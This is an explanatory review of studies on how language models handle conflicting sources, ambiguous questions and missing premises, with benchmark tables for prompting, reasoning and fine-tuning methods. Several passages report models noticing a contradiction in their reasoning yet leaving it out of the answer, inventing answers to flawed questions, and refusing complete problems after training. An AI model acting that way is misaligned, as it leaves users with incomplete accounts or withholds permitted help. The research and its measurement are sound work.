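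The last two rows compare the same model with and without its reasoning mode. With the plain prompt, turning on reasoning mode added less than 3 points. Having the model classify the disagreement first added more than 9 points, even with reasoning mode off. Directing the model's reasoning to the disagreement therefore mattered more than turning on reasoning mode.

The average gain hides large differences between categories. This is the breakdown for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode:

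| Category | Plain | Two-step | Combined | True category supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36.2% | 73.3% | 69.8% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 78.1% | 94.7% |
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 71.0% | 90.1% |

Nearly all of the two-step version's gain came from contested questions, such as whether fasting is good for people with diabetes. The model was twice as likely to present the debate on these questions with the two-step version as with the plain prompt.

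The drop on queries without a conflict is small, about six queries, and may be noise. If it is real, it matters a lot in everyday use, where contested questions are probably rarer than in this dataset. The two-step version gains 37.1 points on contested queries and loses 3.7 on those without a conflict. If every query is one or the other, it does more harm than good when fewer than about one query in eleven is contested.

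#### When the model picks the wrong category

The models chose the right category for only 53% to 65% of the queries, which limits what the method can achieve, because a wrong category can lead the model to the wrong kind of answer. For example, if the model classifies an outdated figure as a matter of opinion, it may present the 2022 and 2024 figures as competing opinions.

A rough calculation suggests that giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a wrong category was worse than giving it none. Without its reasoning mode, the model classified 65.3% of the queries correctly and handled 75.1% of all queries as expected. If it handled the correctly classified queries as well as it did when given the true category (88.0%), it handled only about 51% of the misclassified ones as expected. With the plain prompt, the figure was 65.7%. The misclassified queries may simply be harder, which would make the wrong category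 look more harmful than it was.

Splitting the decision into smaller steps might seem like an obvious fix. Khatri and colleagues tried it in October 2026 with 11 specialised classifiers, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Rather than asking directly for the category, they asked five yes-or-no questions, including whether the results gave different answers and whether all of those answers could be correct. A formula then combined the probabilities. If *d* is the probability that the answers differ and *c* the probability that they could all be correct, then:

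- P(no conflict) = 1 − *d*
- P(complementary information) = *d* × *c*
- P(any of the other three categories) = *d* × (1 − *c*)

Every classifier scored 10 to 24 points lower this way. One did poorly because of the question of whether all the answers could be correct. On contested topics in a small development set, it gave "yes" an average probability of 0.69, almost as high as the 0.81 for complementary information. Even if the classifier gave a probability of 1 that the answers differed, the formula would assign 0.69 to complementary information and leave 0.31 for the other three categories combined. For this reason, the classifier put 89 of 102 contested queries in the wrong category in the main test.

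Asking first whether the topic was contested undid most of the damage for that classifier, but none of the 11 classifiers did clearly better with this approach than with the direct question. These classifiers do not write out their reasoning, so a language model that does might handle such a list of steps better. Still, the example shows that an early mistake in a sensible-looking sequence of steps can affect every later step.

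More reasoning didn't improve the classification either. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70% at its lowest reasoning setting and 66.7% at its default. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3% with reasoning off and 57.9% with it on, although that difference may be noise. Ten of the 11 classifiers matched or beat 61.3% without writing anything, while the Gemini models wrote an explanation along with the category.

This makes the two-step method cheaper. The classifiers cost at most $0.41 per thousand queries, compared with $1.66 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and took less than half the time. Khatri and colleagues also tested sending Gemini 3.8 Flash only the quarter of queries on which a classifier was least confident. For 8 of the 11 classifiers, this combination statistically tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash alone on accuracy, at 25% to 37% of the cost.

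#### A smaller gain in the rerun

Khatri and colleagues then reran the answering step, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the responses and two newer judge setups to evaluate them. The prompts included the category's definition and the expected kind of response.

| Category supplied | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge: Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Chosen by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 89.7% |
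| True category | 95.3% | 96.8% |

The model's own classification added 3.7 points with one judge and nothing with the other. The true category helped with both judges, but by 6 or 7 points rather than 22. With either judge, responses based on 10 of the 11 cheap classifiers scored about as well as those based on Gemini's classification.

With the plain prompt, the same model scored higher here than the 65.7% in the original study, which left less room for improvement. The more lenient scores may be fair, since two people who labelled 100 of the responses also accepted about 90%. But neither judge saw the search results, so they could miss that a response had left out an important view. The hosted model may also have changed since 2025. Together, the two studies make it likely that classifying the disagreement helps on contested questions, but the original gain of 9 points is unreliable.

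If a prompt gives a model the category "conflicting opinions" and also tells it to summarise both sides neutrally, any improvement may come from the instruction rather than the category. Researchers could separate the two effects by supplying the category alone.

### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models can produce the steps without being asked. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on contradictory descriptions of an imaginary map. Each description places one object relative to another, such as 5 units east and 2 units north. In a simpler invented example, B is 2 units east of A, C is 3 units east of B, and A is 1 unit east of C. Each statement could be true by itself, but the three can't all be true together. The conflict is implicit because the reader has to add up the distances to find it.

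The prompt instructed the model to analyze step by step where one object lies relative to another, and to answer "INCONSISTENT" if the information was contradictory. The table shows how often each model gave that answer across 380 questions.

| Model | Trained to reason? | Contradiction reported |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Yes | 99% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 41% |
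| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 31% |
| Qwen2-7B | No | 22% |
| GPT-4o | No | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16B) | No | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 9% |

All ten models received the request for step-by-step analysis, so it can't explain why some did so much better than others. Differences in training probably can. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1, which was trained to reason, reported the contradiction in 58% of cases, compared with 38% for V3. Training alone wasn't enough, because R1 still failed to report the contradiction in more than two in five cases.

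Much of the difference may come from a simpler skill, adding up distances. On consistent maps described in the same way, GPT-4o got about 73% of the east-west relations wrong and o4-mini got none wrong, with DeepSeek-R1 again in between at about 27%. A model that can't add up the distances is unlikely to detect that they are inconsistent.

The test is narrow. Its 380 questions may all concern a single contradictory map, since 20 objects, the number in the paper's other artificial maps, form exactly 380 ordered pairs. Lin and colleagues also don't report how often the models would have answered "INCONSISTENT" on a consistent map, so it's not clear how much of o4-mini's impressive result is due to accuracy.

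Reasoning also seems to help with ordinary documents. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its reasoning mode on questions that came with several documents. In 38.4% of the cases where the reasoning mode did better, the model without it had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting information. This breakdown leaves out the cases where reasoning made the answer worse. It also concerns answer quality, so it doesn't show that the reasoning mode told users about more conflicts.

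#### When the prompt doesn't ask about contradictions

The prompt in the map test included instructions for what to do if the model found a contradiction. Without such instructions, reasoning models have often answered anyway. In Sadowski and Chudziak's tax experiment, the prompt didn't mention contradictions, and the four models that were good at the calculation usually gave the amount for the original case despite the contradiction, even though all four reasoned by default before answering.

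The same four models behaved very differently when a fact was missing. If the case left out Alice's income, they returned the original amount less than 2% of the time. This is probably because the calculation can't continue without an income, whereas a model given contradictory filing statuses can pick one and continue. Reasoning toward an answer may therefore fail to reveal a contradiction that doesn't prevent the model from reaching one. Sadowski and Chudziak saw only the final number, so they couldn't tell whether the models had noticed the contradiction and chosen one status.

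A logic test fits this explanation. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models a chain of rules (if A then B, if B then C, and so on up to F), told them that A holds but C is false, and asked whether F is true. Since A holds, the rules imply C, which contradicts the statement that C is false, so they counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. But a model can still get from A to F by following the rules and ignoring the statement about C.

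Most of the models could follow chains of up to 128 rules almost perfectly when there was no contradiction. When there was one, the models not trained to reason scored essentially zero. The reasoning models did better but remained unreliable. Their scores also depended on whether the contradictory statement came before or after the rules, though the better position differed between models.

These scores probably understate what the models could do. The prompt listed "Indeterminate" as a possible answer without saying that it applied to contradictory premises. A model that detected the contradiction could reasonably answer "True", because the chain leads to F, or "False", because one link is denied. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the scores partly reflect how a model interprets the labels. The test also expected only one word from the models not trained to reason, so their output limit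 was short and left little room to work through the premises. Retesting the same models with a sentence such as "answer Indeterminate if the premises contradict each other" would show how much of the failure is due to the prompt.

### Training a model to write prescribed steps

It is also possible to train a model on the exact steps that a prompt would otherwise prescribe. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, did this with a fixed reasoning format that they call a think trace. A model with this training proceeds as follows:

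1. It labels each document as supporting an answer, partially supporting one or irrelevant, and notes the document's key fact and the quality of its source.
2. It uses these labels to choose one of the five categories of Cattan and colleagues.
3. It writes an answer with citations, or refuses if the documents don't contain enough evidence.

For the library question, the model would note one year for each document, identify the kind of disagreement and then write the answer. The "partially supporting" label is meant to prevent needless refusals when no single document settles the question.

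Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 862 examples, labeled mostly by a panel of language models. They tested these models on 736 other questions, 128 of which could not be answered from the documents. They also tested the original models with prompts of different lengths. The shortest had 40 words and didn't mention the reasoning steps. The longest had 1,965 words and described the categories, the rules for judging documents and the output format in full.

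Their comparison therefore also tests prescribed steps without any training. They tested two other prompting methods, but only on the smaller models. These were demonstrations with reasoning and Chain-of-Note, in which the model writes a note on each document before answering. The table shows how well responses followed the policy for their category, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | 40-word prompt | 1,965-word prompt | Demonstrations with reasoning | Chain-of-Note | Trained, 1,965-word prompt |
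|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.737 | 0.811 | 0.781 | 0.727 | 0.780 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.747 | 0.789 | – | – | 0.821 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.743 | 0.721 | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.805 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.660 | 0.657 | 0.685 | 0.793 |

Spelling out the steps helped the two Qwen models and hurt Mistral-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference is within the margin of 0.034 that Mishra and colleagues treat as noise. Demonstrations and Chain-of-Note didn't help Llama or Mistral either. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and a prompt of nearly 2,000 words may have been too much for some of them. Operators of small models can't assume that a more detailed procedure will produce better answers.

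Training was more dependable, but it had a modest effect on how responses handled conflicts. With the long prompt, three models improved by 0.03 to 0.13 and Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse. The judges were also least reliable on this measure. Their agreement with people had a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.67 between people.

The most striking gain was in deciding when to refuse. No original model had an F1 score for refusals above 0.43 with any of the three prompt lengths tested, while every trained model scored at least 0.83. Chain-of-Note refused none of the 128 unanswerable questions. Knowing when to refuse is valuable, but a user who gets a refusal learns only that the evidence is insufficient, not that the sources conflict.

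With the 40-word prompt, the trained models scored about 0.79 to 0.86 for grounding, while the original models scored at most 0.11. This large difference is also less meaningful than it appears, because a claim counted as grounded only if the response cited a document for it. The short prompt didn't describe the citation format, which the trained models had learned from their examples.

Mishra and colleagues also gave the trained models the true category. This raised the policy score by only 0.013 on average, far less than the 24 points that Cattan and colleagues measured with untrained models. The trained models may already have learned to respond appropriately to most kinds of disagreement. When Mishra and colleagues gave untrained models the true category, grounding scores fell by an average of 0.24. The best-case prompt in Cattan and colleagues' study was therefore harmful on this measure,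 which suggests that how a prompt presents the category matters as much as the category itself.

To test whether the written steps helped, Mishra and colleagues trained two of the models on the same examples with the steps removed. With the 40-word prompt, these models did worse on every measure than those trained with the steps. The steps therefore seem useful, at least during training, although the versions with steps also had 3% to 6% more examples. The steps made the output about ten times as long. The team has not yet tested whether the fixed order matters, or whether a model would learn as much from the same labels presented separately.

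## Getting models to report that a question is ambiguous or cannot be answered as asked

Sometimes the documents agree and there is still no single right answer, because the problem lies in the question. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, give the example "Who played Annie?" The musical has film versions from 1982, 1999 and 2014, each with a different actress. A model that simply replies "Aileen Quinn" has picked the 1982 film without telling the user. It could instead do one of the following:

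- Answer every reading: "Aileen Quinn in the 1982 film, Alicia Morton in 1999 and Quvenzhané Wallis in 2014."
- State an assumption: "Assuming you mean the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn."
- Ask the user: "Which film do you mean?"
- Decline: "I can't answer that without knowing which film you mean."

All four tell the user that the question was ambiguous. Answering the question under every interpretation works best here because the answer is short and the user doesn't have to write again.

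Some questions have too many possible answers to list. Suppose a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A wrong assumption about the weight could harm the dog, but the model can ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose from it. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) prefers both to a bare refusal. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that clarifying questions require an extra round of conversation, while answers covering every reading tend to be long and often don't explain which reading each part belongs to. It recommends pairing each answer with its reading, as in the list of actresses.

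The table shows the main kinds of problem. Most of the examples come from two collections of test questions, *CLAMBER* by Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) and *AbstentionBench* by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025).

| Problem | Example | What is unclear or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two meanings | Tell me about the source of Nile. | The river's origin or a board game |
| Unclear pronoun | When did he land on the moon? | Who "he" is |
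| Unstated time | How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup? | Which tournament |
| Unstated place | When does *MasterChef Junior* start in 2018? | The American or the British version |
| Missing premise | How much prednisone should I give my dog? | The dog's weight |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | Mark Twain wrote it |
| Contradictory premises | How much tax does Alice owe if she files both jointly and separately? | Which filing status applies |

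A model that accepts a false premise has to make up the rest of its answer. For example, the small model OLMo 7B accepted the premise that Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer* and answered that he began it in 1938 and finished it in 1939, and that it came out in June 1938.

### Can models tell that a question is ambiguous?

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) introduced the first benchmark that tests whether models recognise different readings of an ambiguous text, and found the task extremely hard for them. In 2024, Zhang, Qin and colleagues tested whether demonstrations and chain-of-thought prompts help.

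They collected about 12,000 questions, some ambiguous and some not, and sorted the ambiguous ones into eight kinds. Five models from 2022 and 2023 judged whether each of 3,600 questions was ambiguous. Prompts with demonstrations contained one ambiguous and one unambiguous question. Chain-of-thought prompts had the model analyse the question before deciding. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three wordings of each prompt.

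| Model | Plain | Chain-of-thought | Two demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 50.6% | 54.8% | 50.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama2-13B-Instruct | 45.7% | 45.6% | 47.1% | 46.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 55.5% | 51.0% | 46.6% | 52.2% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 50.4% | 53.1% | 46.7% | 54.9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 54.3% | 57.4% | 51.7% | 53.6% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so none of the prompts worked well. Two demonstrations without reasoning lowered accuracy for four of the five models, and ChatGPT needed about 12 to do better than it did with the plain prompt. One or two demonstrations had been enough for conflicting documents, but a yes-or-no judgment has little format for a model to learn from them.

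The smaller models called most questions ambiguous, which also makes ChatGPT look better than it was on the part of the test about missing details, such as a year or a place. This part had four unambiguous questions for every ambiguous one, so a model that always answered "unambiguous" would have scored 80%. ChatGPT scored 63% to 69%, which Zhang, Qin and colleagues describe as excellent performance, and the other models scored 28% to 47%.

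ChatGPT did worst, at 38%, on a category labelled "contradiction". In one example, the model has to infer a rule from labelled sentences and then label "The boar is in the theatre". "The critic is in the restaurant" is labelled X and "The butterfly is in the river" is labelled Y. The rule could be about people or about indoor places, so the example is arguably ambiguous rather than contradictory. In 82% of its errors in this category, ChatGPT missed the problem.

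#### Overconfidence

*CLAMBER* warns that demonstrations and chain-of-thought prompts can make small models overconfident. Zhang, Qin and colleagues sampled four answers to each question and measured confidence by how far the answers agreed. They then calculated the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time has an error of 30 points.

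For Llama2-13B-Chat, the error rose from 28 points with the plain prompt to 45 with chain-of-thought and 44 with demonstrations. For ChatGPT it fell from 30 to 16 and 13. The warning rests almost entirely on Llama2-13B-Chat, because chain-of-thought lowered the error for the other four models and demonstrations lowered it for three of them. (Vicuna-13B's error rose by 4 points with demonstrations.)

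The confidence figures barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones for any model, with or without these prompts. Even if their calibration error had been low, an operator could not have used them to decide when to ask the user.

#### The quality of clarifying questions

The same prompts helped more with ChatGPT's clarifying questions. Human raters found 46% of its questions helpful with the plain prompt and 53% when the prompt combined demonstrations and reasoning. For Llama2-13B-Instruct, the share fell from 33% to 17%. When a detail such as the year was missing, about half of ChatGPT's unhelpful questions were about the wrong thing.

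Later work suggests both problems persisted. *Trick or Neat* (2025) tested models on altered versions of ambiguous sentences and found that most still struggled to identify ambiguity, and some tended to answer "yes" whatever the sentence. In programming, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that even advanced models asked poor clarifying questions about ambiguous requirements. Thinking modes helped them write code when the requirements were complete, but did not reliably help them ask better questions.

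### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* covers a wider range of problems. Its 20 datasets include over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, for example because nobody knows the answer, or because the question omits a necessary fact or assumes something false. It also includes answerable questions, to catch models that refuse too often.

The benchmark measures how often a model abstains, which includes asking for clarification, pointing out a false premise, and noting an ambiguity and then answering every reading. The measure is therefore closer to acknowledgement than its name suggests. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

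Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The table shows averages across the datasets.

| Model | Trained to reason? | Abstained when it should | Correct when an answer existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Yes | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | No | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B | Yes | 43% | 80% |

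With reasoning training, accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points, but abstention fell by 20 to 28 points. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train these models most. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained in 66% of cases with 8 billion parameters and in 68% with 405 billion.

In one test, the researchers deleted everything from a school problem except its last sentence, "How many bolts in total does it take?" The s1.1 model's output referred to an earlier conversation about the Golden Gate Bridge that never took place, and the model answered 1,000,000. On a question about a sliding ladder, its output stated several times that the ladder's length was missing, but the model then chose one of the multiple-choice options.

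The procedure may have exaggerated the drop. The researchers limited the reasoning to about 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1 at least, then appended the words "Final Answer:" before the model wrote its response. This strongly encourages the model to answer, especially when the question lists four options. But when they let s1.1 reason for longer, it abstained no more often, and on some datasets less, even though it solved more of the answerable questions. OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning they could not control in the same way, abstained in 66% of cases overall, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

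#### A system prompt that allows "I don't know"

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before the conversation. It told the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question the user when a request was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a false assumption. It also told the model to choose a multiple-choice option only if the question gave enough information.

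Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often with this prompt, without a significant increase in needless refusals. The researchers consider it useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the models' inability to reason about uncertainty. They may be right, but a clarifying question still helps a user who needs the correct dose for a dog.

#### Newer reasoning models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) mostly confirms the gap. It compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, using questions from *AbstentionBench* and school mathematics problems with a missing fact. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if so. Even then, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions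 of four of the six models were better at abstaining.

The reasoning models also abstained much less reliably than 83 people who answered some of the same kinds of question. But the people first had to label each question "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", while the models wrote a free response. Models find more problems when asked to check for them, so this difference in format may explain some of the human advantage.

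These models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models of late 2026. Stronger models may do better, as the tax experiment by Sadowski and Chudziak suggests for cases with a missing fact.

### When a premise is missing

Removing one fact from a solvable problem gives a cleaner test, because the model's answer to the original shows whether it could solve the complete problem. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, deleted one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and checked by hand that each had become unsolvable. The table shows how often models pointed out the missing number and declined to answer or asked for it, and the average length of their responses.

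| Model | Trained to reason? | Abstained | Tokens, number missing | Tokens, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 54.5% | 103 | 156 |
| GPT-4o | No | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| o1 | Yes | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| s1.1-32B | Yes | 16.0% | 5,024 | 1,896 |

Most reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when the number was missing, and abstained less often than the ordinary models. The exception was o1, which abstained more often than any other model in the table, so training a model to reason doesn't inevitably make it abstain less.

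The models did better when the gap was obvious. One set of problems paired each story with a question from a different story, such as a story about Paco's cookies followed by "How many pencils does she have?" GPT-4o abstained on 96% of these and DeepSeek-R1 on 84%, but s1.1 on only 57%.

Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o check each step of the reasoning for doubts about whether the problem was solvable. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such doubts on 95.5% of the problems with a missing number, on average at about the second step. It then usually went on reasoning and gave an answer. Another model, s1.1, expressed doubts on 100% of these problems.

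These percentages probably overstate how well the models understood the problem. They cover only problems with a missing premise, and a model that often writes "wait" and "maybe" could also do so on problems it can solve. The scoring may also be too strict about final answers. A response such as "assuming he runs once a week, 180 metres" would show the user what was missing, but wouldn't count as abstaining under the published definition.

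A model can also ignore a gap by answering only the part of the question that makes sense. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) classifies about a quarter of its cases this way. One prompt states that quenching and tempering, two ways of treating metal, are the same, and then asks about the role of enthalpy in metallurgy. A model can explain enthalpy well and still leave the user believing the false statement.

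#### Checking the question before solving it

If a model already detects that a question may be flawed, a prompt might get it to act on that. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) told two reasoning models to check first whether they had all the necessary information, report anything missing or ambiguous, and otherwise answer in as few tokens as possible.

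| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: plain → check first | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking: plain → check first |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the gap while reasoning | 45.3% → 56.5% | 52.9% → 72.8% |
| Abstained in the final answer | 18.6% → 52.7% | 21.1% → 65.8% |
| Solved complete problems | 91.8% → 89.1% | 97.5% → 94.0% |

The models abstained roughly three times as often when instructed to check as they did with the plain prompt. Some of the increase came from noticing more gaps, but most came from reporting the gaps they noticed more often. When they had noticed a gap, they abstained about 40% of the time with the plain prompt and over 90% of the time with the instruction to check.

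The downside was small. The models still answered about 99% of the complete problems, so needless refusals explain only part of the drop in correct solutions. The instruction to use as few tokens as possible may explain some of the rest, and an operator could leave it out.

Gu and colleagues then trained the models to judge whether a problem was answerable before solving it. This raised abstention to 88.5% for the DeepSeek model and 72.4% for the Qwen model, but the models now also refused 7.6% and 5.3% of the complete problems, respectively. For the Qwen model, the prompt alone had produced most of this gain.

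### Permitting a question or demanding an answer

Many prompts only ask for an answer, and models then almost never ask a clarifying question. In 2026, Su and Cardie gave ten models, mostly from 2023 to 2025, 1,000 search questions, 575 of them ambiguous. They first asked for an answer and then, in a separate prompt, asked whether the question was ambiguous. The table shows how five of the models did without retrieved documents.

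| Model | Asked to judge: called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Asked to judge: called unambiguous questions ambiguous | Asked to answer: asked for clarification on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models detect the ambiguity but don't show it. The second column suggests that they detect it less well than this implies. GPT-4.1 called three quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also half of the unambiguous ones. If an operator made it ask for clarification whenever this check found an ambiguity, it would do so for about half of the unambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often on unambiguous questions (5.4%) than on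 ambiguous ones.

The last column also excludes some good responses. The judge counted a response as a clarifying question only if it asked the user something, so an answer listing all three actresses who played Annie would have counted as a direct answer.

Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 4.9% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 2.4% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. This matters for retrieval-augmented generation, where a passage that answers one reading of a question can make the question seem unambiguous.

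Simply allowing a model to decline may not change much. Su and Cardie also tested a setting called "refuse if ambiguous". GPT-4.1's accuracy on ambiguous questions was 52.0% with this setting and 53.2% without it. If the model had started refusing many of them, its accuracy should have dropped much further. But this evidence is only indirect, because the paper doesn't give the instruction's wording or the number of refusals.

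None of these studies compared prompts that differed only in whether the model may ask, must check first or must answer. The check-first prompt of Gu and colleagues, which required the model to examine the question instead of just allowing it to object, had the clearest effect. Kirichenko and colleagues used a similarly firm system prompt, which told the model to "ask for clarification instead of providing an answer". An operator who wants clarifying questions should probably require the check, specify when to ask and when to answer every reading, and avoid ending the prompt with a demand for a final answer. They should also test the prompt on clear questions, because unnecessary requests for clarification would soon annoy users.

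## Models that recognise a conflict but do not mention it

When a model answers "1931" although Document B gives 1934, it may have missed the disagreement, or it may have noticed it and left it out of the answer. The user can't tell which. A clear instruction to report conflicts may be enough if the model noticed the disagreement, but if it didn't, the prompt has to help it compare the documents.

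Researchers use three main tests to tell these explanations apart. They ask the model directly whether the documents conflict, look for traces of the conflict in the model's internal activity, or change that activity and see whether the answer changes.

### Asking directly

Earlier experiments by Hou and colleagues and by Sadowski and Chudziak found that models identified most conflicts when asked to check for them but mentioned few when asked for an answer. The models were able to find the conflicts, but they may not have done so while answering, because being asked to check may have prompted them to compare the evidence.

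A similar gap appears when the conflict is between instructions rather than pieces of evidence. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues assigned five small and mid-sized models two opposing personas at once, such as a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. Neither persona had priority. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of direct checks but in only 22% of task answers.

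These percentages are based on different standards. The direct check counted any answer that mentioned a tension, whereas the 22% includes only answers that declared the personas irreconcilable. Another 36% of the task answers mentioned some tension. By the looser standard, the figures are 72% and 58%, so the gap is 14 points rather than 50. The prompts also included an instruction to respond as a single person, which discourages comments about the prompt itself.

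In its task answers, the model often took a side without explaining why. In 45% of them, it followed one persona and dropped the other. In 30%, it tried to combine the two, but about a third of these compromises still favoured one persona. When the personas were the buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer.

The models more often answered from each side in turn when the prompt described two separate personas, and more often followed just one when it merged their traits without naming the personas. Labelling conflicting documents clearly might have a similar effect, but that would need to be tested separately. Documents also differ from instructions because the person who wrote the prompt can see both instructions, while users of a search system often haven't read the documents.

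Direct questions can also fail to reveal that a model has noticed a problem. Luo and colleagues found cases in which a model rated a false document as fully plausible when asked about it, but objected when asked to use the same document for a task.

### Conflicts mentioned only in the reasoning

With a reasoning model, researchers can also check whether a conflict appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. Luo and colleagues did this with documents that contradicted facts the models knew. One document concerns a stabbing victim with fluid pressing on the heart. Doctors should drain this fluid, but the document recommends draining the space around the lungs instead. The user asks for help adding this advice to an emergency department's protocol.

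In the multiple-choice test, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the contradiction much more often in their reasoning than in the justification they wrote for the user. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it more often in the justification. Users may never see a warning that appears only in the reasoning.

This is fairly good evidence that models sometimes notice a contradiction and leave it out, even though stated reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. Cases where the model doesn't mention the contradiction at all are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues say that in the most common failure, the model never registers the contradiction and follows the false document. But they inferred this from what the model wrote, and a model could register a contradiction without writing about it.

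Every model was much more likely to keep the right answer when it mentioned the contradiction to the user. In some cases, mostly from Gemini and Qwen, the model mentioned the contradiction but still chose the false answer, though users can at least check such an answer. In the more realistic writing tasks, the models were about as likely to warn users when the text was for personal notes as when it was for an official protocol, although a mistake in the protocol could do far more harm.

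### Traces in the model's activations

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and later layers use them to predict what comes next. If a model has registered a conflict, its activations should differ between documents that conflict and documents that agree. Researchers test this by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of document apart from the activations alone.

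In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues did this with ContextConflict, a set of 5,781 samples they built from ten existing datasets. For about 30% of the samples, GPT-5 wrote some of the conflicting evidence or added dates.

| Type | Example | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Does activating a certain enzyme reduce lung scarring in mice? (one true statement and two false ones) | 1,004 |
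| Inferential | Did the conductor Miroslav Venhoda love music? (lines of reasoning that point to different answers) | 787 |
| Temporal | Which university did Alvaro Mata attend in 2030? (different universities at different times) | 960 |
| Ambiguity | What is Peter Cusack known for? (a musician and a rugby league player share the name) | 1,000 |
| Granularity | Summarise these reviews of instant soup (they differ in detail and focus) | 1,020 |
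| Perspective | Should the school day be longer? (arguments on both sides) | 1,010 |

Just over half of these samples are not strictly conflicts. The ambiguity samples are about different people or things with the same name, the granularity samples contain compatible answers at different levels of detail, and every statement in a temporal sample is true for its date.

The tasks were still hard for the seven models the team tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The best accuracy was 68.0% on temporal questions, 61.5% on misinformation and 44.3% on inferential questions. For the other three types, the models had to write a balanced summary.

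Yang and colleagues then paired each sample with a version without the conflict and trained probes on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen conflicting input higher than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. For most types of conflict, the AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle and later layers. It rose in earlier layers for ambiguity and temporal samples, which often contain obvious cues such as dates, than for inferential samples and misinformation. The open model GPT-OSS-20B showed similar trends.

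The probes did much worse when the disagreement was subtle. Their AUC stayed high for statements that openly support or oppose a claim, but was near chance for news articles that cover the same event from different political positions without directly contradicting each other. A model that does not mention an implicit conflict of this kind may well have failed to detect it.

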